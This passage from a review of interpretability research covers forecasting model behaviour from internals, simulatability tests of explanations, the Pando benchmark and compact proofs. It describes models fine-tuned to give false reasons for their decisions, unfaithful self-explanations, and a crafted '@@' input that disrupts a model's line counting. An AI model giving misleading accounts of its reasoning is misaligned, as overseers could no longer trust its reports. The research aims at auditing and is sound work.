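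Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. *Violation-detecting heads* attend more to violations in every string. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. Among models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads cause the behaviour they predict. They replaced the attention pattern of every head with a uniform one, which gives equal weight to all earlier tokens, and measured how the labels for new strings changed. This change reduced the number of "false" labels in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if the heads help to apply the nesting rule. It increased the number in models with sign-matching heads, so those heads had made the models less likely to apply the rule, even though they were just as strongly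 associated with it. The results were similar when they ablated one head at a time or used average attention instead of uniform attention.

This reversal applies to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings. But heads can change type, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. Anyone making a forecast would have to classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings. When Li and colleagues did this, ablation tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types. The experiment shows that a part of a network can be a good sign of a behaviour while opposing it, but the heads that an analyst would have used to make a forecast mostly supported the behaviour.

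The researchers suggest that the reversal may occur because sign-matching heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or because they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The heads are unlikely to be leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common.

A second result is a bigger problem for the ablation experiments described earlier. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of 0.6%, but substantially changed the answers to new strings. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts compensate on familiar inputs, as the backup name mover heads did in GPT-2 small, but become unreliable on new ones. An analyst who ablates a part and sees no change on familiar inputs therefore has little reason to conclude that the part won't matter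 on new ones.

### Turning statements into questions

The same team repeated the study with 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. A typical training example turned "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since the two were always the same word in the training data.

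The two rules for forming a question give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The researchers looked for attention heads that, just before the model wrote the question, placed more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head in their first three layers. Having one predicted that a model would move the main auxiliary, with an AUROC of 0.76.

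Checking for such a head predicted behaviour with modest success. Of the models that had one, 76% followed the main-clause rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had one. These figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models followed the rule. Predicting that every model would follow it would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head.

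It is also uncertain what the head detects. The main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it there could equally be detecting the first auxiliary, just as the translation unit might detect either doctors or men. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the predictive heads neither supported nor opposed the rule. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, and do not claim that they are common.

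They also acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They knew the candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to learn which internal signs went with which rule. Nobody can do this with a large commercial model, where any single head also tends to matter less. The forecast also covers only the general rule a model follows. Most of the bracket models followed neither rule perfectly, so even a correct forecast does not determine some individual answers.

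### Ranking image classifiers

A more recent study compares circuits to forecast which of several models will cope best with unfamiliar images. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. They trained 48 image classifiers on three of the styles and kept the fourth for testing. For each classifier, they extracted a circuit for every class in every training style, then calculated

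score = (average similarity between circuits for the same class) − (average similarity between circuits for different classes)

where each comparison is between two styles, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. The score is high if a classifier recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and paintings, but recognises horses differently. It is low if the dog circuit changes with the style, or if the circuits for dogs and horses are hard to tell apart.

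The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the unseen style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in the training styles and 0.58 for CKA, a popular measure of how similar two sets of activations are. The circuit score also did well on two larger collections, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.79. But it needs several training styles, because it relies on comparing differences between them. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

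Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by score becomes stable as the number of sampled styles grows. To conclude that it also matches the ranking by accuracy, they assume that a more accurate model always has a higher score, which they support with experiments but prove only for perfect accuracy. Part of the correlation may also reflect how the classifiers were trained. Those trained with a method designed to find patterns common to all the styles had much higher scores and accuracy than those trained in the ordinary way. In the bracket models, the training settings alone were an excellent predictor for the same kind of reason. However, the score still ranked different architectures correctly when the training method stayed the same.

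A high score helps someone choose between models, but Banerjee and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence that any particular answer is correct.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's individual answers to unfamiliar prompts would be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

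Their methods start from a simple causal model of the task, usually taken from earlier research. For example, the causal model for the task of naming the indirect object has a variable for the position of the correct name. If the prompt mentions Ann and Bob and then says that Bob gave someone a ring, the answer is Ann, so the variable has the value "first".

The next step is to find where the language model represents this variable. The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for a few directions in activation space instead of single units. It takes two prompts, a base and a source, and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along those directions:

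r′ = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source

Here r_base and r_source are the activations for the two prompts, the rows of Q are the directions, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the source prompt mentions Carl and Dana, and its answer is Dana, the second name. If Q has captured the position variable, the swap should make the model answer the base prompt with that prompt's second name, Bob. Training adjusts Q so that such swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible.

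*Counterfactual simulation* then uses these directions to judge an answer to a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and its activation along the chosen directions.
2. Insert the recorded part of the activation into the model's runs on k familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
3. Count how often the result is what the causal model predicts, given the answer recorded in the first step.

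The score is the share of the k runs that give the predicted result. For instance, if the model chose the second name in the new prompt, the inserted activation should make it choose the second name in the familiar prompts. If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The same procedure detects the toy network's failure at (2, 2). Suppose the network should output "yes" whenever its inputs add up to more than 1, and an analyst has located this variable in h1. The network is right on all four inputs in the original table. On (2, 2), h1 is 3 and the answer is "no". Inserting h1 = 3 into the runs on the four familiar inputs gives y = 6 three times and y = 5 once, so the answer is always "yes". None of the four agrees with the "no" at (2, 2), so the score is zero. The analyst learns that the answer is suspect without knowing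 anything about h3, but has to run the network on (2, 2) first.

The second method, *value probing*, takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the chosen directions, using familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. For a new prompt, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A low score suggests that the model's activations don't clearly represent any one value. This method would probably fail on the toy network, because a linear classifier that separates h1 = 0 from h1 = 1 would give h1 = 3 a score close to 1.

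Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, with two changes to each:

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names; reworded as a story |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | Another currency symbol; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Another language; different worked examples |
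| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an added option claiming that A is correct |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages; a reworded question |

The researchers chose these changes because they made the model less accurate, though none of them affects how the task should be solved. The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers used AUC-ROC, another name for AUROC, to measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

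On the changed prompts, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and performed best on eight of the ten changes. The earlier methods were confidence scores, which use the probability the model assigns to its own output, and probes trained to separate correct from incorrect answers without regard to what causes them. When the names were Chinese, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the best confidence score fell from 0.935 on familiar prompts to 0.767.

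The most telling result comes from the task about cities, where the prompt began with two worked examples about cities in a single country, which the researchers varied. The model was right 89% of the time after examples from Vietnam but only 72% of the time after examples from Suriname. The AUC-ROC of a standard confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93. The confidence score was therefore less reliable when the model made more mistakes, which is when a warning is most useful.

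Value probing was less consistent, with an AUC-ROC of 0.870 for prices with typing errors but only 0.611 for Chinese names. On the familiar MMLU questions, even counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than a confidence score (0.785 compared with 0.810), probably because MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law that share only the multiple-choice format. The causal variable was the position of the chosen option, which has little to do with whether the model knows the subject.

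The forecasts are narrower than the study's title suggests, because they predict only whether an answer is right, not what it will be. Both methods require running the model on the new prompt, and counterfactual simulation also requires the finished answer and many further runs. A user could use them to identify a particular answer as unreliable, but a developer can't use them to learn in advance what a model will do with prompts nobody has written yet. The researchers also need a causal model of the task, although the results on MMLU and UnlearnHP suggest that a partial one can be of some use. Distributed Alignment Search assumes that the variable lies along straight directions in activation space, which isn't true of everything a language model represents.

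### Designing an input that misleads a model

Researchers can make some forecasts without a score, by working out from a mechanism which input would disrupt it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than visible lines, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved start the count at the last line break.

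The researchers then examined these heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, some of the heads also attended to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such function. The researchers inserted it into a prompt about chemical elements without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break. As the researchers expected, the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had previously had a probability of 0.79.

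Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions to find out whether any odd string would do the same. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely next token. A few badly disrupted the line-break prediction, and most of these also came from code or served as separators. Strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects, which is good evidence that the researchers had explained the effect correctly. The trick also worked when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

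This is closer to an ordinary scientific prediction than the other forecasts, because it named an input and the kind of mistake that input would cause before anyone had run the model on it. It also concerned a single mechanism that the researchers had studied in great detail, on a task that the model performs very reliably. The prediction depended on looking beyond that task, because prose with regular line breaks would never have contained "@@", and an analyst who used only such text would have had no reason to suspect it.

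### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable predictors are features that cause the model's answers, while Li and colleagues conclude that a predictor needn't be a cause. Both groups have good evidence, and they disagree less than they seem to because they made different kinds of forecast.

Li and colleagues compared many models, and in such a comparison an internal feature can help predict a behaviour because the two share a cause. They give the example of red hair, which genetics researchers have linked to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change their response, but hair colour still helps predict it. Similarly, training that leads a transformer to the nesting rule may also tend to produce hierarchical heads, whether or not the finished model needs them.

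Huang and colleagues compared one model's behaviour across many inputs. A shared origin in training doesn't help here, because the training is the same for every input. If a feature only accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts, it may stop doing so when the prompts change, since the model's answer doesn't depend on it. A feature that produces the answer should remain informative as long as the later layers use it in the same way. They tested this by training probes at many places in the model. Many of the probes predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but only a few still did when the prompts changed, and those few were at places that affected the answer.

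An activation that influences a model's answer is a useful predictor only if it also varies with whether the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. They suggest that the model computes these activations properly whether its final answer is right or wrong. In the indirect-object task, for example, a model has to read the names before it can choose between them. Changing that information would change the answer, but its presence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

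The two approaches also need different evidence. To use a sign that may not be a cause, researchers need a collection of models whose behaviour on the new inputs they already know, so that they can tell which signs to trust. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new, which suggests that such signs predict less well as models become less like those in the collection. To use a causal variable, researchers can work with a single model, but must know a good deal about how it performs the task. In both studies a fixed procedure turned the measurement into a forecast, whereas in *Pando* an AI agent has to work out what the results of interpretability tools imply.

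The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Removing the sign-matching heads from a bracket model to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened the rule instead.

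## Do explanations help people and AI systems predict a network's decisions?

In the forecasting experiments, a fixed procedure turned each measurement into a prediction. Someone who reads an explanation has to make the prediction themselves, and researchers measure how well they do so with a *simulatability* test. They show a reader some of a network's decisions, with or without explanations, and ask what the network will output on other inputs. The usual measure of the explanations' value is

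gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

The reader of the explanation can be a person or another AI model. Researchers can apply the same kind of test to one unit instead of the whole network by scoring a description of the unit on how well GPT-4 can use it to predict the unit's activations.

### How the test works

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of the test, adapted from a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *forward simulation*, the reader studies some examples and then predicts the network's output on new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees an input and the network's output on it, then predicts the output on a changed version of that input.

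Several earlier studies tested readers on the same inputs that the explanations described, which can give the answer away. For example, a reader who learns that h1 contributed 2 to the toy network's output on (1, 1), and that the other units contributed nothing, can predict "yes" on (1, 1) without understanding the network. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. They also showed participants the same examples without explanations first, because people learn something from examples alone.

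The network was wrong on half of the inputs in the pool, so participants couldn't score well just by giving the right answer. They also had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by helping only with a few easy cases. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for an image classifier, instead distinguishes knowledge of birds from knowledge of the model by counting separately how often participants identify a bird correctly and how often they name the class the model chose.

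### Explanations of text and tables

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. One network judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. Another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weights for the most important words or fields
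- a rule, called an anchor, that makes the network's output very likely whenever it applies
- a series of small edits that ends with a different output
- a similar stored case, called a prototype
- a combination of the other four.

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the network's decisions 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. No method had a clear effect on reviews, where accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +3.8 points.

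Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests, but not in the forward tests. This gain isn't evidence for post-hoc interpretation, because the prototype network classifies each input by its most similar stored case and so is partly designed to be explainable. The researchers also made 20 such comparisons, so about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped.

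An explanation can fit the original input but not help people predict the network's decision on a new one. In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the network rated it negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help participants predict the new rating.

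Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. They gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, but those explanations raised their accuracy on census records by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions.

### Heatmaps for image classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images. One group saw no heatmaps. Six groups each saw heatmaps from one attribution method while learning, but not during the tests. An eighth group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

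In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and was wrong on half of the images shown.

The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for three of the methods. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM marks broader regions using the activations of a late layer.

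| Task | No heatmap | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Foxes | 60% | 60% | 56% | 54% |

Heatmaps helped on the first two tasks, but none of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where the classifier looks, but not what it detects there. If the map highlights snow, anyone can see what the classifier is using. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, and the foxes' looked very alike. This explanation is still tentative because the study had only three tasks.

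The researchers also compared usefulness with a standard faithfulness score, which measures how much the classifier's confidence falls without the pixels that the map ranks highest. Methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its answers in words, which might avoid the problem with heatmaps. Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork isn't commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly would not be hard to find.

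Language models wrote related yes-or-no questions for each explanation, and human annotators judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. *Precision*, the share of implied answers that the model being explained gave, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model explained itself before or after answering. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation (correlation 0.012), so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

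However, the study had no comparison group without explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so readers who ignored the explanations and predicted that the models would answer correctly might have done nearly as well.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the missing comparison using questions from the same collection. They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 700 predictions in each condition. The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

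### AI models as readers

Most recent studies use language models instead of people to read the explanations and predict the network's decisions, because this is much cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) introduced this approach for explanations based on concepts extracted from the network's activations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict decisions without using the explanations, in which case their accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the explanations are.

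AI judges also differ from human ones. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time.

The best evidence that models' own explanations have predictive value comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's judgement on a second real case that differed in at most two features. The researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

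normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. For the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%.

But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car carry on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

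Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalised gain only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack, but another capable model's explanation of the same case provides most of the benefit.

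How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage of text. Telling it which sentence an attribution method had identified as most influential for the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential word had almost no effect.

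The models' step-by-step reasoning improved predictions most, by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for justifications written after the answer. Some of this gain comes from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped to predict the other models' answers. In a published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office, which comes close to leaking the answer.

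### The Pando benchmark

If a model explains itself truthfully, a reader may not need tools that look inside it. *Pando* therefore compares models trained to give truthful explanations, misleading ones or none. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or flagging policy violations. Each input has ten fields. For a car, five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price.

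Each model learned a randomly generated decision tree that depends on one to four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on a second tree that shares no fields with the first. The rest learned only the decisions.

The test for each model has three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 sees ten random inputs with the model's decisions. Depending on the condition, it also sees the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool for those inputs.
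2. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule that it thinks the model follows.
3. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other inputs, and the researchers compare its predictions with the model's decisions.

The gradient tool measures how strongly each field affects the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". RelP is the refined version that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits. The logit lens converts the activations of earlier layers into words, as if they came from the last layer. Token similarity compares activations with the model's representations of individual tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

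| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanations | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
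| Tree vote (no AI agent) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Reading the models' own explanations worked better than any tool when those explanations were truthful. Without truthful explanations, the two gradient-based tools added roughly 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

The researchers also proved a limit on what any tool can add for an ideal reader:

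0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's decision on a new input to someone who already has that input, the ten decisions and the explanation. If I is 0.02, for example, the tool can add at most 10 points. If the explanation already determines every decision, I is zero and no tool can help.

The tree vote uses neither a language model nor anything from inside the network, which makes its accuracy perhaps the most sobering result in the table. A program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten observed decisions, and takes a majority vote of the rest. This did nearly as well as plain gradients when there were no explanations, and nearly as well as RelP when the explanations were misleading. Knowing that the rule was a decision tree was therefore about as useful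 as looking inside the network, but an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know what form its rules take.

Gradient-based tools helped the agent find the right fields more than they helped it predict decisions. The researchers scored the fields in GPT-5.1's rule with F1, which is 100% only if the rule names every relevant field and no others. For models with four-field rules and no explanations, RelP raised F1 from 34% to 57%, but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. To predict a decision, the agent also needs to know the thresholds and how the fields combine. Similarly, someone could know that both inputs matter in the toy network without knowing that the answer can only be "yes" when they add up to more than 1.

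### Which field is present and which field decides

To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers measured what each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields depended on in 80 of the car models. Whether a field was part of the model's rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for plain gradients, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which field was being scored, so some fields scored highly whatever the rule. Scores based on sparse autoencoders identified the fields in the rule little better than guessing.

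One model's rule was to output "yes" for any used car. For a used BMW, RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition and a slightly lower one to the price. The sparse autoencoder returned features for the BMW brand, car models, vehicle safety and condition. These features would be active for a description of a used BMW whether the rule depended on the brand, the condition or neither, so they don't show which field determines the answer.

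This analysis didn't include circuit tracing, which is meant to show how a network reaches a decision. The researchers had to cut circuit tracing's output to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit, so useful information may have been lost or hard to find. An AI research agent also spent 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictions. The best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP, which suggests that better instructions alone would not have made the other tools useful for prediction.

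### From planted rules to natural behaviour

Pando's models are small, and their rules are artificial. The researchers argue that tools which fail in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is reasonable but not certain. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma model, so they may have had no features for a rule added later. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original didn't help.

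In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system looks for unexpected responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

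An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models tested or with any of the three AI agents. The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have let it nearly run the experiment itself.

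The reason resembles the one in Pando. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. The study didn't include gradient-based attribution, so it is still unknown whether Pando's most useful tools would help with natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompts not used in training.

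Pando also tests prediction only on familiar kinds of input, since the ten observed cases and the 90 others come from the same ranges of values. Even a perfect score would not rule out a failure like the toy network's at (2, 2).

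## What else could support a claim about inputs nobody has tried?

Testing a network on a sample of inputs cannot rule out unexpected behaviour on the rest, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. Suppose both inputs to the toy network lie between 0 and 1. Their sum is then at most 2, and h3 fires only when the sum is above 2.5, so h3 stays at zero. The account y = 2·h1 − h2 is therefore correct for every input in this range, including those nobody has tried. The proof does not apply to ranges where the sum can exceed 2.5.

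This proof uses the bias of h3 as well as the recorded decisions, and it is very short because the toy network has only three units.

### Worst cases that can't occur together

Proofs about larger networks usually rely on worst-case estimates, which can be too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose we want to prove that the toy network answers "yes" whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at least 1.4. Unit h1 is then at least 0.4, so it adds at least 0.8 to the output. Unit h2 is at most 1, so it subtracts at most 1. Combining the two worst cases gives y ≥ −0.2, which isn't enough to prove that the answer is "yes".

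But these worst cases can't occur together. Unit h2 reaches 1 only at (1, 0), where the inputs add up to 1. If they add up to at least 1.4, x2 must be at least 0.4, so h2 is at most 0.6 and y is at least 0.2. The answer is therefore always "yes". The second proof succeeds because it accounts for how the two units depend on each other.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ possible inputs on average. There are about 16.8 million of these inputs, few enough to run them all. Doing so proves a model's accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers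 wanted shorter proofs that would guarantee a minimum accuracy without running every input.

They first worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore tends to dominate, and the order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

The researchers used this explanation to reduce the number of cases they had to check. In one proof, they showed that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The work then grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size. To reduce it further, they grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for them, or replaced tables of weights with simpler approximations.

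| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with looser worst-case estimates | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input, yet it guarantees accuracy above 95%. The last two proofs differ in how they add up worst cases. The looser one lets the same number in the sequence take different values in two parts of the calculation, much like the first attempt on the toy network.

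More accurate explanations led to tighter guarantees. For example, some proofs assume that the attention scores depend only on the size of each number. This is nearly true of all the models, and the guarantees tended to be tighter for the models that fit the assumption more closely.

The main obstacle was the small irregularities that the explanation left out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately and assumed the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

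### Using proofs to compare explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanism. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied them to networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about how such networks do this.

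Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false. It works in three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads the alternatives in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must also be right.

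The researchers' own explanation, which combined parts of the earlier two, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the program ran three times as fast as checking every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Compact proofs can therefore help researchers choose between explanations that both seem to fit. However, a weak guarantee doesn't prove an explanation false, because the problem might be how the researchers turned that explanation into a proof.

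Checking every input can also hide gaps in an explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes earlier work on networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. In one study, researchers described the MLP by listing its result for every input. Such a list isn't feasible for larger inputs and doesn't explain how the MLP produces the results. According to Wu and colleagues, later researchers found that the MLP's units approximate an integral by adding up many small pieces, and used this to put an upper limit on the network's error without a full list.

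### How far formal guarantees reach in 2026

People wrote these proofs by hand for each kind of network, which isn't practical for a large language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of learned features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The proof follows the error in the rebuilt activations from one layer to the next:

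εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify an earlier error, and tₗ is the new error it adds. If each layer could double earlier errors and add 0.1 of its own, the bound on the error after ten layers would be about 102, even if the actual error were tiny.

The researchers tested the method on language models trained to write simple children's stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters. They obtained useful limits within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. By penalising this during the crosscoder's training, they raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the rebuilt activations. Even so, they describe the method as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

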